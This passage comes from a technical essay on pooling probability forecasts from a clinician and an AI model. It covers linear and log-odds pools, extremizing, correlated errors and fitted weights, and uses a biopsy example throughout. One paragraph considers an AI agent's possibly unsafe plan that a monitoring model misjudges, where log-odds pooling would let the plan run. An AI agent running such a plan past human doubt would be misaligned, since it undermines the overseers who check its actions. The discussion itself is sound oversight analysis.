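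That is a much weaker guarantee than beating the better source. In every column of the table, one source scores better than the pool. That source is the model if the patient is ill and the clinician if not. A pool can beat both sources only over many cases, and only if each source is sometimes the worse one.

With equal weights, the linear pool's Brier score is the average of the two sources' scores minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between their probabilities. Suppose the clinician scores 0.045 over many patients and the model scores 0.035. The pool then beats the model only if the mean squared difference is more than 0.02, which means that the two probabilities typically differ by about 14 percentage points or more. That is a large gap for a disease with a base rate of 5%. If the two sources had equal scores, any disagreement would be enough for the pool to beat both.

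The link to scoring rules shows what the choice of pool implies, but not which pool the clinic should use. The logarithmic score treats 1% and 0.1% as very different, while the Brier score treats them as nearly the same. Neyman and Roughgarden suggest that whoever cares about such differences when scoring forecasts should also care about them when pooling. The distinction can matter even to a clinic that biopsies only above 10%, and so would send the patient home at either probability, once there is a second source. A calibrated 0.1% reflects much stronger evidence than 1%, so it should do more to offset the model's 30%.

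### Why averages are underconfident

Even if both sources are perfectly calibrated, their average usually isn't. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients are ill, and each source, like the calibrated model in the earlier example, assigns a 30% probability of illness to a high-risk group of 1,000 and 2.2% to the other 9,000. If the two sources' evidence is independent, the patients divide as follows.

| Groups | Patients | Ill | Observed rate | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
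|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high-risk | 232 | 180 | 78% | 30% | 30% |
| One high-risk, one low-risk | 1,537 | 240 | 16% | 16% | 9% |
| Both low-risk | 8,231 | 80 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Both pools greatly underestimate the risk when the two sources agree that it is high, and overestimate it when they agree that it is low. The logarithmic pool also underestimates the risk for the 1,537 patients on whom the sources disagree. It gives them 9%, so the clinic would send them all home, even though 240 of them are ill. The independent-evidence formula matches the observed rate in every row.

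Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any linear pool (weighted average) of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and too close to the base rate.

An equal-weight linear pool of two calibrated sources can't be calibrated if the sources ever disagree. The proof uses the average, over all cases, of the probability multiplied by the outcome (1 or 0). For a calibrated source, this equals the average of its squared probabilities, because the event happens in a fraction p of the cases to which it gives p. For the pool, it equals the average of the two sources' squared probabilities. If the pool were calibrated, it would also equal the average of the pool's own squared probabilities. But the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares unless the numbers are equal. For 2% and 30%, the two quantities are 0.026 and 0.045. The direction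 of this inequality means that when the pool's probability rises by one percentage point, the event's frequency rises by more than one point on average.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that the disagreement that makes the linear pool underconfident also improves its score. If the pool's 16% is right, its expected Brier score is 0.16 × 0.84, or 0.134. The same calculation gives 0.020 for the clinician's 2% and 0.210 for the model's 30%, which average 0.115. By these figures, the pool should score about 0.02 worse than the sources' average, but in the table above it scores 0.02 better. The pool's underconfidence is the gap between these two results, about 0.04, which is twice the effect of disagreement.

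Some underconfidence can be useful in practice. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the earlier result to forecasts of any numerical quantity and found that linear pooling tends to make forecasts less confident. They suggest that this helps explain why linear pools have done well in so many applications, because the pooled forecasts are often overconfident to begin with. A clinic that has already recalibrated both sources loses this benefit. Ranjan and Gneiting recalibrated the pool as well, using a curve fitted to past cases.

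### Extremizing

Suppose a disease has a base rate of 5%, and the clinician and the model each give a patient a 20% chance of having it. Linear and logarithmic pooling both return 20%, because both average the estimates. But each estimate is above the base rate, so each reflects evidence that multiplies the odds of disease by 4.75. If the two sets of evidence are independent, the combined odds are ¼ × ¼ × 19, or 1.19, which is a probability of 54%. Extremizing corrects for such an underestimate by moving the pooled probability further from the base rate.

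The right combined probability depends on facts that can't be inferred from the two probabilities alone, such as whether the forecasters saw the same evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip that lands heads. Each correctly gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. If they saw the same flip, the combined probability is also 2/3, but if they saw separate flips, it is 4/5.

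A simple formula has one adjustable number, a:

extremized log odds = base-rate log odds + a × (pooled log odds − base-rate log odds).

If the pooled log odds are an equal-weight average of two sources' log odds, a = 1 leaves the logarithmic pool unchanged and a = 2 gives the independent-evidence formula. In the running case, a = 1 gives a probability of 8.6% and a = 2 gives 14%. The probability crosses the biopsy threshold at about a = 1.3, so the clinic's decision depends on how much the sources' evidence overlaps.

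Many extremizing methods start from 50% instead of the base rate, which is equivalent to dropping the base rate from the formula. This can be disastrous for rare events. With a = 2, extremizing the shared 20% from 50% lowers it to 6%, and the patient who most needs a biopsy would go home without one. Extremizing from the base rate raises it to 54%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast is more extreme than a 30% forecast even though it is closer to 50%.

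Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) ran the best-known test of extremizing in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*. They took predictions by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, averaged the log odds and multiplied the average by a constant. This method had a better Brier score than the others they compared, including the median and a recalibrated linear pool. Even without extremizing, averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities. The result is encouraging, but it comes from crowds of human forecasters, whereas a clinician and a model are only two sources. The formula also pushes the average away from 50%.

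Extremizing can also be overdone. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the public forecasting site Metaculus, multiplying the average log odds by 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened the logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386. The logarithmic score probably worsened because the extremized forecast was very wrong on a few questions. A multiplier that fits one period may also fail in the next if the forecasters become better calibrated.

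The pooled probability should sometimes move back towards the base rate, which Lichtendahl and colleagues call anti-extremizing. In one of their examples, loans have an unknown default rate, and every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at first. Two experts each see the outcomes of two loans. One sees two defaults and gives the next loan a 75% chance of default, while the other sees one default and gives it 50%, so their average is 62.5%. If they saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and the right probability is 67%. If they had one loan in common, that loan must have defaulted, because both of the first expert's loans did. They then saw only three loans, two of which defaulted, so the right probability is 60%, which is closer to the starting point of 50% than the average is.

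Overconfident sources, like shared evidence, are a reason to extremize less. If a model's 20% corresponds to an observed rate of 30%, extremizing will make the error worse. It is therefore better to recalibrate each source before extremizing, so that *a* corrects only for separate evidence.

### The dispute over averaging probabilities or log odds

People who combine forecasts disagree about which average should be the default. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear pool, and several commenters defend log odds.

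The essay's first argument concerns three events, exactly one of which must happen. Three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. One reader suggests rescaling the three figures to 33.3% each. The author objects that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two. This defect doesn't affect a clinic that asks only one yes-or-no question.

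A stronger argument for the linear pool is that it is exactly right under one clear assumption. Suppose one source has used all the available information, the other adds nothing, and the clinic can't tell which is which. If each is equally likely to be the good one, and one gives 2% and the other 30%, then half of such patients have a 2% risk and half have a 30% risk, so the average risk is 16%. No comparably simple assumption makes a plain average of log odds exactly right. The essay concedes that neither average is the right method when the sources have independent evidence. If two such sources both give 25%, the combined probability is 10% when the base rate is 50%, and 50% when the base rate is 10%.

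Another objection in the essay is that an unreliable source can have an unlimited effect on an average of log odds. This is most serious when the stakes are high. Suppose an AI agent proposes a plan that would cause $1 million of damage if it is unsafe, and stopping the plan costs $1,000. An engineer gives a 10% probability that it is unsafe, and a monitoring model gives one in a billion. The linear pool is 5%, for an expected loss of $50,000, so a company using it would stop the plan. The logarithmic pool is about 0.001%, for an expected loss of about $11, so a company using it would run the plan. That is a bad gamble if there is even a modest chance that the engineer is right and the monitor has missed something. No realistic set of past cases could show that the monitor's one-in-a-billion estimate is calibrated.

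Defenders of log odds have their own examples. In one from the comments, nine people give a lottery ticket a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth gives it one in ten. The average probability is about 1%, which would make the ticket look like a great investment. Another reader answers with a counterexample that uses the same numbers. Nine people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence, and all give one in 100 million because a match seems unlikely. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds that every variant of the COVID-19 virus contains it, and gives one in ten. The tenth person is foolish in the lottery example but is the only informed person in the virus example.

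In a third reader's simulation, averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. The probability of an event started at 50% and moved at random until the event resolved, and each expert saw its value at a random time. Experts who looked later knew more and tended to see more extreme values, and averaging log odds gives these values more influence. However, the simulated experts were all calibrated, so the result provides little evidence about sources that are confident for bad reasons.

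Averaging log odds also did somewhat better on real forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.116 on the Metaculus questions, against 0.122 for averaging probabilities. Part of this advantage may arise because an average of log odds is usually more extreme, which makes up for some underconfidence. A linear pool with the right amount of extremizing might do about as well. The median question also had 78 forecasters, so one careless person had much less influence than either source has in a pool of two.

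For a human and an AI model, the reliability of extreme probabilities seems to matter more than the choice of average. One compromise is to pool log odds but set a floor on the probability each source can report. With a floor of 0.1%, the logarithmic pool in the example of the unsafe plan would be 1%, and the expected loss would be about $10,000, enough to stop the plan. The floor should be roughly the lowest probability that past cases can support. However, a floor also limits a source that has decisive evidence. It may therefore be better to let the clinician report a fact such as a mislabelled scan separately, so that the clinic can discard the model's output instead of averaging it.

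### Which rule suits which conditions

The last column gives the result in the running case, with equal weights for the pools.

| Conditions | Suitable rule | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| One source is right, the other adds nothing, and nobody can tell which | Linear pool | 16% |
| Very low probabilities are unreliable and missing the event is costly | Linear pool, or logarithmic pool with a floor | 16%, or 8.6% if the floor is 2% or lower |
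| Several outcomes that people may later merge | Linear pool | 16% |
| Both sources are calibrated and use nearly the same evidence | Logarithmic pool | 8.6% |
| Both sources are calibrated, their evidence is independent and the base rate is known | Independent-evidence formula | 14% |
| Both sources are calibrated, their evidence partly overlaps and the base rate is known | Logarithmic pool, extremized from the base rate with a between 1 and 2 | 8.6% to 14% |
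| One or both sources are overconfident | Recalibrate first, then choose from the rows above | Depends on the correction |

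## Correlated errors and when pooling can help

In the running case, whether the patient should have a biopsy depends on how much the clinician's evidence overlaps with the model's. Overlap also limits how much pooling can help, because combining two estimates doesn't remove the errors they share.

### Evidence that both sources have used

Suppose the clinician and the model have both looked at the same scan. Each source's log odds then have three parts:

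clinician's log odds = base-rate log odds + scan + clinician's own evidence

model's log odds = base-rate log odds + scan + model's own evidence

The independent-evidence formula adds these two lines and subtracts the base rate once, which still counts the scan twice. To fix this, the clinic should subtract the scan's contribution as well. The base rate and the scan together give the log odds that someone would reach from the shared evidence alone, so

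combined log odds = clinician's log odds + model's log odds − log odds from the shared evidence alone.

This is exact if, among patients with the same outcome and the same scan, the clinician's own findings don't help predict the model's findings. The table applies it to the clinician's 2% and the model's 30%.

| Probability from the scan alone | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 2% | 30% |
| 3% | 22% |
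| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 30% | 2% |

If the scan alone gives 10%, the clinician's own findings cut the odds by 82% and the model's other records multiply them by 3.9. Applying both factors to odds of 1 to 9 gives 7%, so the patient goes home. If the scan alone gives 30%, the model has added nothing to it. The clinician has seen the same scan and more, so the combined probability is her 2%. For the same two estimates, a more suspicious scan gives a lower combined probability, because both estimates already include the scan.

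The correction also matters when the sources agree. If both give 20%, the independent-evidence formula returns 54%. The right answer is 36% if the scan alone gives 10%, and 20% if the scan alone gives 20%. A clinic could estimate the scan-only probability by training a small model on scans only and calibrating it on past patients.

Forecasters with the same inputs may still use different evidence. Satopää and colleagues count only the information that a forecaster actually uses. Two people can listen to the same campaign speech and get different evidence about the election because one attends to the content and the other to the audience. Similarly, if a clinician looks at the outline of a lesion and a model responds to its texture, their evidence may overlap less than their shared scan suggests.

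Trick and Rothkopf (2021), in *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation*, worked out how a statistical model should treat such overlap when nobody can separate the shared evidence from the rest. Their method uses past cases to learn how each classifier's probabilities are distributed for each true outcome, and how strongly those probabilities are correlated across classifiers. The more correlated the classifiers are, the less certainty their agreement should add, and at a correlation of 1 it should add none. The combination could still outperform the individual classifiers when they were highly correlated. One likely reason is that the method also learns and corrects each classifier's biases.

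### The best weights for two correlated estimates

The effect of correlation on the weights is easiest to see with a numerical quantity. Suppose the clinician and the model both estimate the diameter of a tumour in millimetres, and neither is too high or too low on average. The clinician's errors have a standard deviation σ_H, the model's have σ_M, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. If the clinician's estimate gets weight w, the mean squared error of the weighted average is

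w²σ_H² + (1 − w)²σ_M² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Hσ_M.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the human:

w_H = (σ_M² − ρσ_Hσ_M) / (σ_H² + σ_M² − 2ρσ_Hσ_M).

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published this result in 1969. The table shows what it implies when the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 mm and the clinician's 1.5 mm. The model alone has a mean squared error of 1.

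| Error correlation ρ | Best weight on the clinician | Error with the best weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 0.95 | 1.41 |

If the errors are independent, the best weight for the less accurate clinician is almost a third, and including her estimate at that weight cuts the mean squared error by 31%. At a correlation of 0.3, she still helps if the clinic gives her a weight of 0.23, but an equal-weight average is slightly worse than the model alone, because equal weights beat the model only when the correlation is below 0.25. When the correlation ρ reaches σ_M/σ_H, or 0.67, her best weight is zero and her estimate adds nothing to the model's.

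When the correlation is above 0.67, the best weight on the clinician's estimate is negative. She then tends to make the same errors as the model, only larger, so if her estimate is above the model's, both are probably too high. For example, if she measures 12 mm, the model measures 10 mm and the correlation is 0.8, the best estimate is about 9.5 mm. Few clinics should try this, because a small mistake about the correlation would make the estimate worse instead of better.

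### A test that uses Brier scores

For probabilities, the clinic can skip the correlation and use three numbers from its records: the two sources' Brier scores and their disagreement, meaning the mean squared difference between their probabilities. As shown earlier, an equal-weight linear pool scores a quarter of the disagreement below the sources' average, so it beats the better source only if

worse score − better score < ½ × disagreement.

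With a weight w on the worse source, the pool's Brier score is

w × (worse score) + (1 − w) × (better score) − w(1 − w) × disagreement.

Giving the worse source a small weight w adds w times the gap between the two sources' scores to the pooled score and subtracts almost w times their disagreement. Some positive weight therefore helps if the gap is smaller than the disagreement. The best weight on the worse source is (disagreement − gap)/(2 × disagreement).

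Suppose the clinician scores 0.14, the model scores 0.10 and their disagreement is 0.06. The gap between their scores, 0.04, is more than half of the disagreement, so equal weights do worse than the model alone, scoring 0.105. But the gap is less than the whole disagreement, so giving the clinician some weight helps. Her best weight is one sixth, which gives a score of 0.098. That improves on the model alone by less than 0.002, so the clinic may reasonably decide that it isn't worth the clinician's time.

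This is the same rule as Bates and Granger's, because the denominator of their formula is the mean squared difference between the two estimates. Correlated errors lower the disagreement, which makes the test harder to pass.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, derives an equivalent condition from geometry. With n past cases, each source's predictions form a point in n-dimensional space, and so do the outcomes. Every linear pool lies on the line segment between the human's point and the model's, and the best pool is the point on that segment nearest to the outcomes. It beats both sources only if it lies strictly between their two points. This requires the human's predictions to differ from the model's in a direction that corrects the model's errors, and by a large enough amount.

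Geometrically, pooling can help only if the step from the model's point to the clinician's forms an angle of more than 90° with the model's error, which is the step from the outcomes to the model's point. In the example with scores of 0.14 and 0.10, the angle is about 97°, so the clinician's disagreement with the model is mostly unrelated to the model's mistakes and corrects them only slightly. The best pool therefore removes less than 2% of the model's squared error.

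The test applies only to linear pools, which can waste much of the information in two sources. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, two sources with independent evidence each had a Brier score of 0.0406. Their equal-weight linear pool scores 0.0376 and the independent-evidence formula scores 0.0322, so linear pooling achieves only about a third of the possible improvement. A clinic whose sources barely pass the test may still benefit from a better formula.

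### Opportunity and risk

When each answer is either right or wrong, a count of past cases shows the most that choosing between the human and the model could achieve. The opportunity is the share of cases where the human is right and the model wrong, and the risk is the share where the human is wrong and the model right. Someone who always knew which source to trust would be wrong only when both are, so their accuracy would equal the model's accuracy plus the opportunity, which is also the human's accuracy plus the risk. Choosing between the sources can therefore improve on the accuracy of the better one by at most the smaller of the two shares.

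In the first section's example, with the model right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the human in 800, the opportunity was 6% and the risk 16%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 2% of cases instead of 4%, and the opportunity would have been 8%. If the human had been wrong in every case where the model was wrong, the opportunity would have been zero, even with both accuracies unchanged.

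Actual selection falls short of this limit. Overriding the model adds a correct decision when the person is right and loses one when the model is right, so more than half of the overrides must be correct to improve on the model's accuracy. In the example, only 40 of the 120 overrides were correct.

Ferrario proposes perfect selection, which means choosing the better source in each case, as the standard for high-stakes work, instead of the better source's average performance. In one of his examples, a combination has an average loss of 1 and the better source has an average loss of 2, but perfect selection would have no loss because one source had none in each case. Ferrario proves that no selection rule can beat this standard, and neither can any pool whose result always lies between the two probabilities. This is because the higher probability scores best if the patient is ill, and the lower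 one does if the patient is healthy.

The standard helps find cases in which one source gave a good answer but the combination did worse. But meeting it by choosing between the sources requires knowing in advance which is right, so failing to meet it isn't a reason to reject a combination that beats both sources on average.

Combining separate evidence can also improve on choosing the better source every time, because the combined probability can be higher or lower than both individual estimates. Suppose the clinician and the model each give a patient an 8% chance of disease, which is below the threshold for a biopsy, so neither estimate alone would lead to one. If their evidence is independent and the base rate is 5%, the combined probability is 13%, which is above the threshold, and the patient should have a biopsy.

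### When the model's quality is uncertain

The best weights depend on the model's accuracy, which a clinic with a new model may not know. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) studied when a person can be sure of benefiting from a model whose accuracy is unknown.

They assume that the person knows her own accuracy and that her estimates are calibrated. She also knows how closely the model's estimates follow hers, because she can easily ask it about many cases. But outcomes are hard to observe, so she has only a lower bound on how closely the model's estimates follow the truth. A scientist who uses a language model to predict experimental results is in this position, since a prediction takes seconds and an experiment may take months.

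If the model has at least some known positive relation to the truth, and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, some positive weight on the model is guaranteed to reduce her mean squared error. If the errors are positively correlated, a guarantee is possible only if

γ < δ × (noise share of the person's estimates).

The conditions use covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sources' errors, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's estimates and the truth. The noise share is the part of the variance in the person's estimates that remains among cases with the same true value. When the errors are more correlated, pooling can therefore help only if the model is better, the person's estimates are noisier, or both.

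In their set-up, this is equivalent to the model's estimates having a higher covariance with the truth than with the person's estimates. Suppose the person's mean squared error is 0.40, and the model's estimates have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.40 with hers. If she can be sure that the model's estimates have a covariance of at least 0.50 with the truth, she can guarantee a reduction in her mean squared error of (0.50 − 0.40)²/1, or 0.01. If she can only be sure that this covariance is at least 0.30, any positive weight on the model's estimates could increase her error.

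The condition is so strict because the covariance is uncertain. If she knew it was exactly 0.30, she could give the model a weight of −0.1 and also gain 0.01. Since it might be 0.30 or 0.50, she doesn't know whether the weight should be negative or positive.

Byun and Wilder prove a similar result for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to pay for an experiment. Their rule overrides the person only when doing so would be justified at every plausible value of the model's quality. In simulations of numerical estimates with an error correlation of 0.8, their method beat the person alone only when her estimates were noisier than the model's. All of these guarantees are relative to the person alone, so the model alone might do even better.

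### Interpreting measured correlations

Errors on yes-or-no events can be highly correlated even when the sources share no evidence, so the correlation is easy to misread. In the example of 10,000 patients, the two sources had independent evidence, but the correlation between their errors (probability minus outcome) is 0.85. Most patients got a low probability from at least one source, and when both sources gave a low probability to a patient who turned out to be ill, both errors were large and in the same direction. Those errors matched because of the outcome, so they are little help in judging whether the sources used the same evidence.

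A better way to look for shared evidence is to calculate the correlation between the sources' log odds separately among ill and healthy patients. In this example, both correlations are zero. The Brier test is enough to decide whether a linear pool will help.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions from Metaculus. Excluding questions whose answers had probably leaked into the training data raised it to 0.78. Spiro concludes that the models act as "a single oracle with noise" and contrasts the figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. That comparison is fair only if the earlier research measured errors on similar yes-or-no questions.

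The Brier test is more favorable to pooling. GPT-4o scored 0.183 and Claude 0.161, and Spiro's figures imply a disagreement of about 0.06 between them. The gap of 0.022 is less than half of that, so an equal-weight average would score about 0.157, slightly better than Claude alone, despite a correlation of 0.82 between the two models. But the models overlap heavily, and averaging can't fix the fact that all three overestimated the chance of "yes".

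Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of expert forecasters and those of GPT-5 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Adding GPT-5's forecasts to the experts' brought no measurable improvement.

The figure of 0.96 is hard to trust, however, because the paper reports a mean squared error of 0.514 for the human forecasts. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, reported 0.096 for the median forecast of superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, and 0.121 for the median forecast of the general public. Individual forecasters are usually less accurate than a median, but a group of experts shouldn't have twice the error of always answering 50%.

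Byun and Wilder don't explain the number. They describe the human data as expert forecasts on 181 questions, matched with the true outcomes. GPT-5's error was also implausibly high, at 0.451, and fell to 0.216 when the researchers told it to give an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. That instruction should make a competent forecaster much worse. One possible explanation is that the analysis matched some forecasts with the wrong outcomes or reversed their coding, which would also inflate the correlation by making both sources appear badly wrong on the same questions. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the 0.96 correlation is weak evidence about how much people and models overlap.

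Their other dataset, which contains forecasts of the effects found in 43 social-science survey experiments, looks more reliable. The correlation between human errors and those of GPT-5-mini was 0.22. After calibration, the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.00524, and adding the model reduced it by about 3%, to 0.00510. The gain was small partly because the model was much less accurate than the people, with an error of 0.0285.

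The researchers also tried to make the errors negatively correlated by changing the prompt. They asked the models to predict and correct human errors, to reason differently from a human explanation, or to answer without background information, among other strategies. Only one of 12 combinations of strategy and dataset turned a positive correlation negative. The "unreasonable prediction" prompt moved the correlation on the social-science experiments from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's own error rose to 0.0351, but the combined error fell to 0.00490, about 6% below that of the human forecasts alone.

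The relation between human and model can also change from one topic to another. When Byun and Wilder fitted weights on other topics and applied them to experiments on immigration attitudes, the error was about six times as high as with weights fitted on immigration attitudes. For several other topics, using weights fitted elsewhere made little difference. A hospital that has found good weights for one disease therefore shouldn't assume that they will work for another.

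### Why people and models make the same errors

Some cases are hard for both people and models. If a tumour is too small to appear on a scan, every source that relies on the scan will give a low probability of cancer, even if their methods differ. Only new evidence, such as a blood test, can correct the error.

Training labels can cause the model's errors to coincide with the overseer's in a less visible way. Suppose a hospital trains its model on radiologists' readings instead of biopsy results, and radiologists tend to miss a certain kind of early tumour. Those scans are then labelled healthy in the training data, and the model learns to give them low probabilities, as the radiologists do. If the hospital also uses radiologists' readings to evaluate both the model and the radiologists, it will count their shared mistakes as correct answers. Evaluating both against biopsies and follow-up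 avoids this.

Models may also receive human judgements as inputs. Karger and colleagues gave some models the human crowd's current forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, and comparable background figures on the other questions. With this information, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall Brier score improved from 0.136 to 0.122, and all of the improvement came on the market questions. Such a model is more accurate, but it is less useful to someone who has already seen the market forecast. Both estimates then reflect the crowd's forecast, so anyone who combines them by adding log odds should subtract the crowd's log odds to avoid counting that forecast twice.

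A model can have access to the crowd's forecast even if nobody deliberately supplies it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that models can find human forecasts in their training data or through a search tool and match the crowd's accuracy by copying them. The paper recommends measuring how much a model improves on the crowd, which is also what matters for pooling.

Models may also have learned human biases from text. Spiro compared the average errors of models and human forecasters across five topics, such as technology and geopolitics. For questions resolved before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.87. This fits the idea that models learned existing human biases, but five topics are very few, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. For later questions, the correlation was −0.28, though the sample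 was even smaller.

Models can also influence people, most directly when someone sees the model's answer before giving her own. Spiro looked for a broader effect in 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than one would expect if both were moving towards the truth. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out.

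### Are models becoming more alike?

There is some evidence that AI models make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong, so models didn't count as similar merely because both were often right. Agreement was substantially higher between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. The paper infers that as models improve, their remaining errors become more alike.

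Replacing the human source with a second model can make the pool less accurate, even when the model is more accurate than the person. Suppose two models both have a Brier score of 0.10 and a disagreement of only 0.01. Their equal-weight linear pool scores 0.0975. If the second model were replaced by a person with a worse score of 0.12 but a disagreement of 0.06 with the first model, the pool would score 0.095. A later section covers how Steyvers and colleagues modelled this trade-off between accuracy and disagreement.

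Similarity between models doesn't show that they are becoming more like people, and there is little direct evidence on whether they are. It is clearer that the accuracy gap between models and people has narrowed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, against 0.081 for superforecasters. At those scores, an equal-weight linear pool beats the superforecasters only if the mean squared difference between the two sets of forecasts is above 0.04, which means they typically differ by more than 20 percentage points.

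The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 update, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found that the best AI systems now do about as well as superforecasters. If a person and a model have equal scores, averaging their forecasts with equal weights would improve the score by 0.01 if the forecasts typically differed by 20 percentage points, but by less than 0.001 if they differed by 5. A model could match an expert's score by finding new evidence or by learning to reproduce expert forecasts, and only the first kind of model would help an expert much.

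## Fitting the combination on past cases

A clinic that has records of both probabilities and the outcomes can fit the combining rule to them, rather than guess how much the two sources' evidence overlaps. It should first check whether the clinician's estimates add any information to the model's. If they don't, the best rule is to use the model alone.

### Testing whether the human adds information

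A clinician can be less accurate than a model and still have information it lacks, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show whether she does. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test based on swapping her judgements between two patients who have identical data but whom she judged differently, where only one turned out to be ill. If she knows nothing beyond the data, she is as likely to have picked the wrong patient as the right one, so swaps should improve her accuracy as often as they reduce it. If swaps nearly always reduce it, she has information that isn't in the data.

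They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, whom doctors had either admitted or sent home. They compared the doctors' decisions with a standard risk score based on nine items, such as blood pressure. Admitting every patient with a score above 1 would have been right more often than the doctors were (60% against 55%) and would have caught almost as many of the patients who needed care (98% against 99%). But among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine items, swapping the doctors' two decisions within each pair would have made them less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in only 2. The doctors evidently used something that the score leaves out, perhaps whether a patient was taking blood thinners.

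The clinic can run the same test on pairs of patients the model gave the same probability. A simpler check, which Alur and colleagues also mention, is to fit one rule with the clinician's estimates and one without, and see which predicts better on cases not used to fit either rule.

A human may add information about only some patients. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) forms groups of cases that a set of algorithms can't tell apart, and fits a separate rule to the human's judgements in each group. In one test, eight algorithms all diagnosed a collapsed lung in the same 148 of 500 chest X-rays. The reported percentages imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, so replacing the algorithms' answers with hers would have raised the number correct only from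 106 to 107. A fitted probability makes better use of her judgement, because 79% of the patients she called positive in this group had the condition, compared with 49% of those she called negative. The test took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the truth, so some of her apparent knowledge may be habits that radiologists share.

A person's knowledge may improve the probability estimate without changing the decision. A doctor whose threshold for acting is 10% would act at both 49% and 79%. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that consulting a person is worth exactly the expected gain from the cases in which her information moves the probability across the action threshold. The study paired an X-ray classifier with five radiologists on five conditions. The radiologists' labels improved the logarithmic score by 0.39 on average, a large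 gain. But in the cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, the label made no difference to the action 11% of the time with a threshold of 50%, and 97% of the time with a threshold of 83%. The clinic should therefore also count how many past decisions the clinician's estimates would have changed.

### Logistic regression on the two log odds

If the clinician does add something, the clinic can fit

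combined log odds = a + b_H × (clinician's log odds) + b_M × (model's log odds).

Software finds the three numbers that give the best logarithmic score on past patients. Several earlier rules are special cases, shown here for a base rate of 5%.

| Rule | a | b_H | b_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model alone, with Platt scaling | fitted | 0 | fitted |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
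| Same pool, extremized from the base rate by 1.3 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Independent-evidence formula | 2.94 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the fit gives a = 0.5, b_H = 0.6 and b_M = 0.7 (invented numbers). For the patient with estimates of 2% and 30%, the combined log odds are 0.5 + 0.6 × (−3.89) + 0.7 × (−0.85) = −2.43. This is a probability of 8.1%, so the patient goes home.

These three numbers together set the weighting, extremizing and recalibration. The ratio of the coefficients gives the clinician 46% of the weight and the model 54%. Their sum, 1.3, is the amount of extremizing. Extremizing by 1.3 from a base rate of 5% requires a constant of 0.88, which would give this patient a probability of 11%. The fitted constant is 0.38 lower, which cuts the odds by about a third and reverses the decision in this case. A lower constant is appropriate if the two sources' probabilities tend to be too high.

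A low coefficient for the clinician can mean that she is overconfident or that the model already covers most of her evidence. The clinic doesn't need to know which, because the regression corrects for both. An idealized case shows how overlapping evidence affects the coefficients. Suppose the two sources are calibrated and equally good, and their log odds follow bell curves with the same spread among ill patients as among healthy ones. If r is the correlation between the sources' log odds within each of those groups, the best value for both coefficients is 1/(1 + r). At r = 0 both coefficients are 1, which gives the independent-evidence formula, and at r = 1 both are 1/2, which gives the logarithmic pool. With r = 0.5, the patient's probability is 10.2%, barely enough for a biopsy.

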